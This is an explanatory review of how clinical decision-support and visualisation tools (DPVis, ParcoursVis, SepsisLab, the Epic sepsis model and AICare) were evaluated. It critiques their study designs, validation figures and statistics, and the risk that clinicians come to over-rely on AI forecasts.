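The practice continues in newer work. Huang, Lu and Ma (2026), in *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis*, built a tool to study how cancer care teams change during treatment and how patients' estimated risk of death changes with them. They used the records of 505 patients with breast, lung or colorectal cancer, of whom 112 died. Hospital software logs which staff read or write each clinical note. A model turns these logs into a growing network of notes and staff, and estimates each patient's risk every week. A second, simpler model suggests which kinds of staff activity are associated with higher or lower risk.

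The developers demonstrated the tool live over Zoom to 13 participants in one session and 11 in another. The experts came from the research collaboration behind the tool. Some people attended both sessions, and the participants included members of the visualisation and machine-learning team, so the sessions did not provide 24 independent judges.

The experts still raised serious objections. The main example in the first session compared two colorectal cancer patients. Each had 230 health professionals involved in their care, but their average estimated risks were 86.5% and 46.0%. One clinician asked whether the two had the same stage of cancer and had started treatment equally soon. If not, the difference in risk might come from the disease and have little to do with the care team. Another asked whether the tool was meant to predict survival or to explore how care works, since much of what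 determines survival lies outside the staff network. Experts also warned that a burst of contact between clinicians may simply mean the patient has complications.

In response, Huang and colleagues chose patients with the same stage of cancer for the second session, and they now present the tool as a source of hypotheses, not as an explanation of survival. Experts involved in a project can still criticise it, and those who know the data may well ask better questions than strangers would.

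The experts' criticism depends on what the developers show them. In both comparisons that Huang and colleagues describe, the patient with the higher estimated risk had died and the other had survived. The experts could discuss why the estimates differed, but these examples gave them no chance to see the tool assign a high risk to a survivor. A demonstration is also unlikely to reveal how the developers chose their patients. They needed records from three months before diagnosis to a year after it, so they excluded people who had died before the year ended, for whom a warning might have mattered most.

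The tool also has a slider that reduces one kind of activity and shows the projected effect on risk. With 20% less surgery-related activity, the first patient's average risk rises from 86.5% to 96.9%. Huang and colleagues stress that this isn't a causal effect. The projection also comes from the simpler model, not from rerunning the model that produced the original risk. Experts in a guided session hear this caveat from the developers, but a doctor using the slider alone could easily conclude that more surgery would have helped.

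Evaluations like these persist partly because visualisation researchers and clinical researchers mean different things by validation. According to von Wyl and Bernard (2025), in *Grand Challenge*, clinical researchers expect measured effects and confirmation on independent groups of patients at several sites, while visual analytics researchers judge whether a tool is usable and produces insights. DPVis did well by the visual analytics standard, but its evaluation had hardly begun to meet the clinical one.

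Recruitment is another reason, because doctors have little time and those who already collaborate on a project are by far the easiest to recruit. Fan and Zhou (2025) reviewed 78 papers on medical visualisation in *A Design Study Process Model for Medical Visualization*. They observe that evaluations usually have few participants and that medical experts find controlled studies more convincing, and they advise developers to run a pilot to work out how many participants a controlled study needs. Yet they evaluated one of their own earlier tools with numerical benchmarks, a case study with one expert and an evaluation by three.

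### Letting outsiders judge the discoveries

Developers who can't find many outsiders to use a tool can still ask a few to judge what its users discovered. A team in France has planned such an evaluation for ParcoursVis, which displays the routes that millions of patients take through treatment. *ParcoursVis* (Assor, Sereno and Fekete, 2025) describes a branching diagram in which the height of each branch shows how many patients followed it. The tool makes no forecasts, but its developers face the same problem of evaluating software that experts use to explore patients' histories.

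In the initial feedback, a doctor who explored data on non-cancerous prostate enlargement spent so many hours with the tool that his wife thought he had a new video game. Six other health professionals and a computer scientist tried it on emergency department data, and all seven completed their tasks.

The doctor had believed that surgery cured these patients, but he found that 18% of them resumed treatment afterwards. This finding is more informative than his enthusiasm about how engaging the tool is, because other doctors can check the figure and say whether it is new to them and whether it should change what they tell patients.

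This is the idea behind insight-based evaluation, in which researchers collect the observations that users make and rate their quality. In *Understanding Expert Exploration in EHR Visualization Tools*, Assor and Fekete (2025) planned such a study with five to ten doctors and nurses from Paris emergency departments. Each would explore the data for 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then rate their own insights. Two senior emergency physicians who had not taken part in the sessions would independently review the anonymised insights for correctness, importance and practical use. The participants would also rate one another's insights.

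The independent review has not yet produced any results. Assor and Fekete piloted the exploration session with two emergency physicians, who produced only a few insights. The researchers then decided to improve the tool and the plan before continuing. The *ParcoursVis* project page lists no later paper that reports the review.

Reviewers may also disagree. *Characterizing the Quality of Insight by Interactions* (2020) used similar criteria to grade insights about drugs and their targets. It measured agreement with tau-b, which is 1 when two sets of grades put the insights in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau-b was 0.42 for whether an insight was broad or deep, 0.29 for correctness, and 0.25 for value to the field. With two reviewers, as in the French plan, a low rating might reflect a poor insight or a strict reviewer.

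*The Validity, Generalizability and Feasibility of Summative Evaluation Methods in Visual Analytics* (2019) describes it as a practical advantage that researchers can collect insights without knowing the right answers in advance. But simply counting insights also gives credit for false ones, so correctness needs particular care. An outside physician can judge whether it would matter that 18% of patients resume treatment, but someone has to query the database to find out whether it is true.

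The pilot was still informative because its two participants were newcomers. One headed an emergency service and had more than 25 years' experience, and the other had worked in emergency medicine for two years. They explored 476,109 visits to three hospitals, and both found it hard to reach conclusions they could act on. For instance, the diagram showed patients in a "Waiting Area" but not what they were waiting for. The physicians also wanted to know how patients had arrived, whether they had gone home or to a ward, and which had died.

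Assor and Fekete note that the clinicians who helped develop ParcoursVis already knew which data were available. These clinicians had probably learned to work around gaps in the data. The newcomers also found the move from training straight to free exploration too abrupt, a problem that doesn't show up when a developer operates the tool.

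## A sepsis forecast designed from clinicians' complaints about an existing alert

Many American hospitals keep their records in Epic's software, which includes a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, asked six clinicians what was wrong with the model's alerts. They designed a tool called SepsisLab based on the answers and showed it to the same six clinicians. Other teams have tested the Epic model on hundreds of thousands of hospital stays, so the complaints can be compared with data from those stays.

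Sepsis can kill within hours of the first symptoms, but a blood culture, the standard test for the underlying infection, takes at least eight hours. Doctors therefore can't wait for the result to decide whether to give antibiotics. They also have to judge whether a patient has sepsis now and whether it is likely to develop soon.

### Interviews that began with a recent patient

The researchers approached colleagues and contacts, then asked them to refer others. They recruited five physicians and one nurse, all from the same hospital, with 4 to 17 years' experience in emergency, intensive care or internal medicine. All six had used the Epic alert. Referral is a quick way to find busy people, but clinicians may well refer colleagues who share their views, so agreement among the six is weaker evidence than it looks.

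The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 35 minutes on average. Interviewers first asked each clinician to recall a recent sepsis case and explain how they had reached the diagnosis, then asked how they had used the alert in that case. This order is sensible because someone who has just described a real patient is less likely to answer in generalities. The clinicians' accounts fitted four steps: form hypotheses about what is wrong, gather data, test the hypotheses against the data, and decide what to do. The questions about the alert were less careful. The script included the question "Useful or not at all?", which leaves little room for an answer in between.

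Two researchers then coded the transcripts, attaching short labels to passages so they could compare what different people said. Each researcher first worked alone, drawing labels from the transcripts instead of a fixed list. They then agreed on a common set of labels and went through the transcripts again. For example, one physician's remark that the alert ran "three to four hours behind" the doctors would count as a complaint about lateness. Coding makes it harder to base a whole design on one memorable quotation, though it can't show how common a complaint is at other hospitals.

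### From complaint to feature

The clinicians' first complaint was that the alert came too late. It often fired after a doctor had recorded sepsis, ordered tests and started antibiotics. Hospital policy still required a response, so somebody had to stop and enter a note that treatment was under way.

They also complained of false alarms. One emergency physician said that doctors in her department already faced more than 20 interruptions an hour, and that inaccurate alerts became background noise. The score was hard to interpret as well. The software lists how much each factor contributes to it, but only one of the six knew this, because the list is hard to find in the interface. Five said they ignored the score, partly because they didn't know what to do when it was high or low.

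Zhang and colleagues considered the fifth complaint the most fundamental. The alert addresses only the final decision, which doctors feel most qualified to make themselves. It does not help them form hypotheses or gather data, which is when they lack information. One participant said a reminder from the software to think about sepsis would be enough. Another wanted to know which tests to order and when.

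The researchers turned these complaints into requirements and then into features.

| Complaint | Requirement | Feature in SepsisLab |
|---|---|---|
| The alert comes after the doctor has acted | Predict ahead, even from little data | A risk curve that extends four hours into the future |
| Most alerts are false | Predict more accurately | A different model, based on a recurrent neural network |
| The score is hard to interpret | Give an explanation that is easy to find | A ranked bar chart at the top of the panel |
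| The score doesn't suggest a next step | Suggest actions | Up to five laboratory tests, with a preview of their effect |
| The alert addresses only the final decision | Help with hypotheses and data | The curve, tests and preview together, with the decision left to the clinician |

SepsisLab also shows an uncertainty range around the curve. The researchers added it because the clinicians had described making decisions with few test results, though none of the five complaints was that the Epic score lacked such a range.

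Some of the links in the table are weak. The clinicians wanted to know why an obvious case of sepsis could score lower than a less obvious one. The bar chart ranks tests by how much their results would reduce the uncertainty, so it helps a doctor choose a test but doesn't explain the current score. Hospital policy required the notes, so a better model would not remove them.

### One patient on the screen

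Mr Novak, an invented patient, came into hospital with pneumonia 15 hours ago. His doctor has his temperature, pulse and blood pressure, but no lactate result or white blood cell count. Lactate often builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and infection often changes the white cell count. Zhang and colleagues use the same two tests in their illustration of the screen, but the risks here are made up.

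SepsisLab draws Mr Novak's past risk as a solid line and his predicted risk for the next four hours as a dashed line, which ends at 55%. A grey band around the dashed line shows how much the forecast depends on the missing results. To calculate the band, the software fills in those results with plausible values drawn from a bell curve, computes the risk, and repeats this many times with new values. Suppose the standard deviation of the resulting risks is 13 percentage points.

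The software then works out how much each missing test would reduce that spread. For lactate, it draws 500 possible results. It holds each result fixed in turn, varies the other missing values and measures the spread again. If the average of the 500 new spreads is 5 points, then:

expected reduction from lactate = 13 − 5 = 8 points

If knowing the white cell count would leave an average spread of 12 points, that test would reduce the spread by only 1 point, so lactate goes to the top of the list. When the doctor selects lactate, a red line and a narrower red band preview the forecast. She can also select several tests to see their combined effect before anyone takes blood.

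The doctor orders the lactate test and the result is high. The forecast rises to 70% and the band narrows. She can now treat Mr Novak, order more tests or wait.

She could easily misread the narrower band. It shows only the uncertainty from missing results, not the possibility that the model is wrong about patients like Mr Novak. If every result were in, the band would disappear, but the model could still be wrong.

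SepsisLab uses a second measure of uncertainty to decide whether to recommend tests at all. If p is the predicted probability of sepsis, the measure is:

e = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

SepsisLab recommends more tests when e is above 0.25. With natural logarithms, e exceeds 0.25 at any risk between about 7% and 93%. Mr Novak's risk of 70% gives an e of 0.61, so the software would still recommend tests after the high lactate result. A doctor who waited for the recommendations to stop could delay Mr Novak's antibiotics.

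Zhang and colleagues tested the recommendations on old intensive care records. They deleted all the laboratory results, to imitate patients who had just arrived, and had the software choose which to restore. The area under the curve was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% that the software chose, and 0.90 with all of them. RT Magazine reports a similar result from later work on the system, where adding 8% of the recommended data improved accuracy by 11%. These experiments suggest that the model can predict nearly as well with a few well-chosen tests as with all of them. But old records can't show the value of a test that no doctor ordered, or whether a doctor would order the recommended tests or treat the patient any sooner.

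### The same six clinicians try the prototype

The researchers invited all six clinicians back to evaluate the prototype, which they loaded with ten patients from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised intensive care records. Five were chosen at random from a group who had developed sepsis, and the other five came from a group who had not. The clinicians thought aloud as they explored the screen, then answered questions about whether they liked the design, would use it every day and would trust it. Each session lasted about 30 minutes, including the questions, which would leave less than three minutes per patient if a clinician viewed all ten.

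All six clinicians liked seeing the risk over time and said they would use the test recommendations. Two said the design made them feel less like they were competing with the software. The preview helped some of them understand what the model was doing. One physician described a patient whose score would go from 5 to 15 with the suggested test. One test result could raise the score that much, but another might lower it, and nobody checked whether he understood this.

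Another physician said that if the model needed certain tests, "I will order those labs". Zhang and colleagues present this as a sign of good collaboration, but it could equally be an early sign of over-reliance, because he didn't mention checking whether the patient needed the tests. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that clinicians might depend too much on the software.

The clinicians also wondered whether such a complex model would be reliable, and one warned against showing too much information at once. Another physician said the future curve would be useful "if that model is good and consistent", and hoped somebody would show that its forecasts matched what happened to patients. Two wanted the preview to include treatments, which would make the forecast a form of treatment advice.

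The way the two systems were compared favoured SepsisLab over the Epic alert. The clinicians had used the alert on real shifts, where it interrupted them and required them to write notes, but had spent only half an hour with a SepsisLab prototype that wasn't connected to their record system and didn't interrupt them. Some of what they disliked about the alert might return if a hospital put SepsisLab into use.

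Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the clinicians made more accurate decisions with SepsisLab or would have treated patients sooner. They knew which five of the ten patients had developed sepsis, so they could have begun to test accuracy by asking each clinician to judge every patient before and after seeing the forecast. That would have given 60 pairs of judgements and, if any forecasts were wrong, shown whether the clinicians noticed.

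### The complaints checked against hospital records

Hospital records strongly support the complaint that the alert comes late. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of the Epic model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured its performance three times, each time with a stricter rule about which scores to count.

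| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

A model that guesses at random has an area under the curve of 0.5, so the Epic model was no use for spotting sepsis before the doctors did. Kamran and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the model uses antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the alert fires for a condition she already suspects. Two of the six clinicians had noticed alerts firing just after they entered their own orders, but researchers needed a large set of records to measure the pattern and suggest a cause.

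The pattern also appeared in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments there. Half of the sepsis patients who triggered an alert did so only after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

This evidence also raises a doubt about SepsisLab. The clinicians wanted a warning before they would have recognised sepsis themselves, but SepsisLab forecasts whether sepsis will begin within four hours, which may be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition of the condition. If SepsisLab's onset times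 are close to that definition, a warning four hours ahead would come about three hours after those clinicians would have started treatment. In May 2026, epocrates reported that American regulators had cleared a warning system that monitors patients before a clinician suspects sepsis, which is closer to what the six clinicians had asked for.

The records also support the complaint about false alarms, although Zhang and colleagues describe the problem confusingly. They give the alert a "sensitivity threshold" of 13% and a false positive rate of 87%. Taken literally, the second figure would mean that the alert fires for 87% of all patients without sepsis. The numbers make more sense if 13% of alerts are correct. That would be close to the 12% reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), an earlier Michigan study in which the model flagged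 6,971 hospital stays and 843 of them involved sepsis.

### Patients the alert missed

The same Michigan study found that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, a fault that none of the six clinicians' complaints covered. Zhang and colleagues had assumed the opposite, writing that the alert gives so many false alarms to avoid missing any possible case.

Interviews would miss this because clinicians remember the false alarms that interrupt them, but see nothing on the screen when the model misses a patient. A doctor who then diagnoses sepsis in the usual way has no particular reason to look up the earlier score. Researchers can count the missed patients only by starting from everyone who had sepsis and checking which of them the model flagged.

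Interviews at one hospital also can't show how performance varies between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, covering 11 sites. The pooled area under the curve was 0.65 (range 0.54 to 0.72), whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Clinicians at a cancer centre and at a small community hospital could therefore give honest but very different accounts of the same software.

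A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, using the model in different workflows, had published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. Whether the model improves outcomes is a separate question from how well it ranks patients.

The interviews found problems that would not have appeared in the records. A log can record that a nurse dismissed an alert, but not that she was unsure what it was for, or that five of six clinicians had never heard of the built-in explanation. A hospital that relied on accuracy studies alone might buy a better model and put its explanation where clinicians would again miss it.

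### A better model with the same false alarms

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

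The new version also warns much earlier. In the sepsis cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. But its scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count. Several of the six clinicians had wanted help at this point, when they first see a patient.

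False alarms remain common. When Wong and colleagues set the alert to catch 60% of sepsis patients, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These figures may slightly overstate the alert's performance, because the alerts were live during the study and could have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the new version on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians the scores. The area under the curve was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition and ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the Sepsis-3 figure fell to 0.75. The new version is clearly better than the old one at finding sepsis early, but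 part of its apparent accuracy comes from scores produced after doctors have begun to investigate.

A model can have a good area under the curve even when clinicians feel that its alerts are mostly noise. Researchers usually evaluate only the highest score from each hospital stay, but this model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a clinician can face repeated alerts for the same patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 stays both with one score per stay and hour by hour, using a version of the model that the hospitals had not tuned. With one score per stay, the area under the curve was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. In the hourly analysis, which is closer to what the six clinicians were describing, the area under the curve was 0.62 and there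 were 24 false alerts for every true one.

Muting repeat alerts could address clinicians' complaints but make the alerts less accurate. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because they found that silencing alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced their number. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the area under the curve dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later alert that would have come just before sepsis began. The simulation can't account for a doctor who keeps watching a patient after the first alert, so it may exaggerate the harm. Still, a hospital that mutes alerts should check how many sepsis patients it misses as a result, because its clinicians will probably notice only that the interruptions have stopped.

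## A risk-trajectory display compared with ordinary records by 16 clinicians

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Yinghao Zhu and colleagues tried to measure whether clinicians judged patients better with AICare, the risk display the team had developed, than without it. SepsisLab's developers never measured this for their tool. Sixteen clinicians in China judged some patients with AICare and others from ordinary records. They found the work less demanding with AICare and felt more confident in their judgements, but the study was too small to show whether those judgements were more accurate.

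### What the clinicians saw

AICare estimates the risk of death within a year for people with kidney failure on peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen to filter the blood. For women expecting twins, it estimates the risk of a spontaneous birth before 37 weeks. It makes a new estimate at every visit.

Mr Lin, an invented patient, has been on peritoneal dialysis for three years. His risk curve in AICare has risen from 15% to 60% over the past year. Each point forecasts his risk over the following twelve months, so the curve shows how the forecast has changed and stops at today's visit. A second line shows his albumin, a blood protein that tends to fall when a patient is malnourished or has chronic inflammation. The size of each dot on that line shows how much weight the model gave that value.

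A list next to the curve ranks all of Mr Lin's measurements by their weight in the prediction at the latest visit, and clicking on one adds its history to the chart. A large language model writes a short summary with advice. On a separate page, his doctor can see how the prediction model treats a given albumin level in other patients.

A large dot shows Mr Lin's doctor what the model used, which may be different from what she should treat. She could easily misread the weights as treatment advice. *Mortality prediction with adaptive feature importance recalibration for peritoneal dialysis patients* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier version of AICare, trained on 656 patients. That model gave a worse outlook to patients with low creatinine, and the team recommended keeping creatinine at 900 μmol/L or above. But creatinine is a waste product that comes mostly from muscle,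 and Ma and colleagues themselves suggest that a low level reflects muscle loss and poor nutrition, so raising creatinine would not restore the muscle.

Ma and colleagues illustrated the display with two patients who died after the model raised their estimated risk. The 2026 study was a harder test because the researchers deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong.

### Five patients with the tool and five without

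Thirteen of the 16 participants worked in nephrology and three in obstetrics. They ranged from medical students to chief physicians and included two nurses. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts, and several of the paper's authors work at the same hospitals. A medical student may well hesitate to criticise a tool that senior doctors at her hospital helped develop.

Each participant judged ten real, anonymised patients from their own specialty. The researchers knew these patients' outcomes but did not tell the participants. After a ten-minute tutorial, each participant used AICare for five patients and a static summary of the records for the other five. For every patient, they chose one of four risk bands (0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or 75–100%) and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

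This is a within-subject comparison, which compares each person's results under one condition with their results under the other. It works well when people differ a lot. Suppose one doctor rates her workload at 60 with ordinary records and 54 with AICare, while another rates hers at 30 and 24. Both ratings are 6 points lower with AICare. If the first doctor had used only AICare and the second only ordinary records, the difference between the two doctors would have hidden that drop.

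People also get faster with practice, so whichever condition comes second has an advantage. The researchers counterbalanced the order, with nine participants starting with AICare and seven with ordinary records. This roughly cancels the effect of practice, but participants may also carry over habits from the first half. A doctor who has just seen AICare rank albumin first for several patients may start checking albumin first in ordinary records too, which would make the tool look less helpful than it is. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial, in which readers also switched conditions, and analyzes carryover separately. Zhu and colleagues report the effect of order only for trust, where it made no difference.

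Some patients are also harder to judge than others. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 physicians each worked through six cases, and the researchers used a statistical model that accounted for differences between cases and between physicians. The AICare paper doesn't describe adjusting for differences between cases. If one set of five patients was easier and more participants saw that set with AICare, part of the difference would come from the patients.

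Besides the forecast, AICare has interactive charts, which the static summary lacked. A doctor might find Mr Lin's record easier to read just because AICare plotted his albumin. A third condition, with the charts but no forecast, could have shown how much the AI contributed.

### Useful, fairly usable and fairly trusted

Participants rated the usefulness of AICare's four main features from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 79.7, or about 4.2 on the original scale. The risk curve scored highest, at 82.8, which is the score it would get if five participants rated it 5 and the other eleven rated it 4.

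The average System Usability Scale score was 63.9, a little below the usual benchmark of 68. With 16 participants, that gap could be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the average among all similar clinicians. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) sets out the usual calculation:

interval = mean ± t × standard deviation / √n

Here n is the number of people, and t is a multiplier from a standard table, which is larger for smaller samples. For 16 people, t is 2.131. The standard deviation of the usability scores was 13.72, so:

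63.91 ± 2.131 × 13.72 / 4 = 63.91 ± 7.31

The interval runs from about 56.6 to 71.2, so AICare could be clearly harder to use than the average system or slightly easier. Hyzy and colleagues recommend reporting this interval with every usability score, but the AICare paper gives only the mean, standard deviation, median and range. The interval assumes that the participants resemble a random sample, so it doesn't correct for how the researchers recruited them.

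Smaller groups give much wider intervals. The eight participants at a regional hospital in Xuzhou gave AICare an average usability score of 72.2, and the three obstetricians in Beijing gave it 55.0. The obstetricians' interval runs from 33 to 77, which is too wide to tell us much about obstetricians in general. *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values* (2018) warns that the usual interval formulas work poorly for small samples of ratings and can give intervals that go beyond the ends of the scale. This happens with the obstetricians' usefulness score of 66.7, which has an interval from 28 to 106 on a scale that stops at 100.

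Zhu and colleagues also seem to misinterpret some of the usability answers. They score each of the ten statements from 0 to 100 and label the five unfavourable ones as reversed, so that a low score is bad. "Cumbersome" scored 35.9, and they conclude that many participants found AICare cumbersome. But the ten scores average only about 57, when they should average 63.9, the overall result. They do give exactly 63.9 if we assume that the unfavourable statements were not reversed and that one missing answer was counted as zero. In that case, 35.9 measures how much participants agreed that AICare was cumbersome, and on average they mildly disagreed.

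Four participants still criticised the risk chart when it showed several indicators at once, using words such as "messy" and "overwhelming". An obstetrician wanted explicit risks at 28 and 34 weeks of pregnancy instead of general text. Developers can learn what to fix from these comments, but not from the average of 63.9.

Trust averaged 5.18 out of 7. The researchers cite the scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury but changed several of its statements, for instance by adding one about whether the explanations honestly reflect the model's reasoning, so the score is hard to compare with results from the original scale. They also combined trust and distrust into one average, although Scharowski and colleagues had found that two separate scores fit people's answers better.

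The participants gave these ratings without learning which forecasts had been wrong, so they could not judge how often AICare was right. Their trust could reflect how plausible it looked.

### Less effort and more confidence

The main comparisons between the two conditions are below. Each p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if AICare had no effect.

| Measure | Participants analysed | Ordinary records | AICare | p |
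|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, 0 to 100 (lower is better) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | .023 |
| Confidence, 1 to 5 | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | .018 |
| Time per patient | 12 | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | .774 |
| Correct judgements | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | .619 |

The differences in workload and confidence were significant at the conventional threshold of p < .05, but those in time and accuracy were not. The workload score is the average of the Task Load Index ratings, without the weights used in the original procedure.

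The evidence for the first two effects is reasonable but not strong. Running several tests makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. Holm's correction, a standard way to allow for this, would require the smallest of these four p-values to be below .0125, and neither .018 nor .023 is. Zhu and colleagues used Holm's correction for follow-up comparisons between pairs of conditions. Researchers disagree about when to correct across different outcomes, so missing this threshold doesn't make the results wrong, but another study would need to confirm them.

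Because a lower workload score can also mean that a doctor has stopped checking the forecasts, the accuracy results matter a great deal.

### Four more correct judgements

The researchers analysed accuracy only for the eight participants in Xuzhou, who each made five judgements per condition, or 40 in total for each condition. They counted the two lower risk bands as a prediction of survival and the two higher bands as a prediction of death.

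| Group | Correct with ordinary records | Correct with AICare |
|---|---|---|
| All eight participants | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Five seniors | 14 of 25 (56%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Three juniors | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |

The gain in accuracy amounts to four more correct judgements. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 20 percentage points to a gain of 40, so AICare could have made these clinicians much more accurate or noticeably less accurate. The interval is based on the spread of the participants' scores and assumes that a person's score in one condition is unrelated to their score in the other.

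Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe accuracy as "maintained", but a non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed. *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis* (2010) criticises the same mistake in research on how happiness and obesity spread between friends, where researchers treated effects as zero because they couldn't distinguish them from zero. To show that accuracy was maintained, the AICare team would have needed to decide in advance how large a loss was acceptable, then recruit enough clinicians to rule out a larger one.

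The paper also leaves out half of the accuracy data. The other eight participants made 40 judgements in each condition, and the researchers knew those patients' outcomes too. The researchers say they analysed only the group with robust outcomes and enough participants for a valid comparison. But they could have published the other counts with a warning about the small sample.

The scoring also discards information. If a doctor puts Mr Lin's risk at 25–50% and he dies, her judgement counts as wrong, although people with a 40% risk often die. If she moves from that band to 0–25% after seeing AICare, her score stays the same, even though her second judgement is much further from what happened. A score that used all four bands would have reflected the change.

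### Three deaths or five

Before the study, the kidney model performed well in validation, with an area under the curve of 0.898 on patients it had not been trained on. This means it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived about nine times out of ten. On the ten patients used in Xuzhou, the area under the curve was only 0.643.

Some of that drop is deliberate, since the researchers chose patients for whom the model was wrong. An estimate from only ten patients is also very unstable. Even so, participants worked with forecasts much less accurate than 0.898 suggests, and the study can't show how well they would have done with typical ones.

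The paper is inconsistent about how many patients died. It lists five deaths and five survivors among the ten Xuzhou patients, but reports that the model correctly predicted 66.7% of the deaths and correctly identified 85.7% of the survivors. With five deaths, the model could have predicted 60% or 80% of them, but not 66.7%. The percentages fit three deaths, of which the model predicted two, and seven survivors, of whom it identified six. The reported area under the curve also fits these counts. They give 21 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, and the model would have ranked 13.5 of those pairs correctly, counting a tie as half.

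The paper lists three deaths and seven survivors for the Beijing kidney patients, so perhaps someone swapped the two hospitals' figures. The correct count affects how to interpret the participants' accuracy, which was 62.5% with ordinary records and 72.5% with AICare. If seven of the ten Xuzhou patients survived, a doctor who predicted survival for everyone would be right 70% of the time, so the participants would have done worse than this rule without the tool and barely better with it. If five survived, the rule would be right only 50% of the time, and the participants would have done better than it both with and without the tool.

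The model was right about eight of the ten patients, so someone who followed every forecast would have scored 80%, more than the participants did with AICare. The participants must have rejected some correct forecasts. Zhu and colleagues included the wrong forecasts to see how clinicians would handle disagreement, but they don't report accuracy separately for right and wrong forecasts, so readers can't tell how often participants accepted the wrong ones.

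*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of similar size, did separate them. The tool it tested highlights behaviours in a child's notes and suggests whether the child has autism. Clinicians judged two children with the tool and two without. Overall accuracy was 57% with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that wasn't significant. But when the tool was wrong, none of the trainees' judgements were correct, compared with 67% of the fully trained clinicians'. This points to a possible danger that the overall figure doesn't show. The percentages come from very few judgements, though, and only a larger experiment with planted errors can measure the effect properly.

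Clinicians could instead judge each patient twice, first without the AI and then with it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin disease this way. After seeing the AI's answer, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. AICare's researchers couldn't count such reversals because nobody judged the same patient in both conditions. But a second look may help even without AI, and clinicians can be reluctant to change their first answer.

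### Why more confidence can be a warning

A doctor who is unsure about Mr Lin may repeat a blood test, ask a colleague or see him again in two weeks, but if she is sure, she may do none of these. A tool that makes doctors more confident without making them more accurate leaves the number of errors unchanged and makes each error less likely to be caught. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* similarly notes that excessive confidence may stop physicians from recognising their own mistakes.

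Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy even without AI. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with internal medicine residents, differences in confidence explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. AI also seems to change confidence more often than it changes decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents reread mammograms with an AI's output. The residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings and their classification in only 9.7%.

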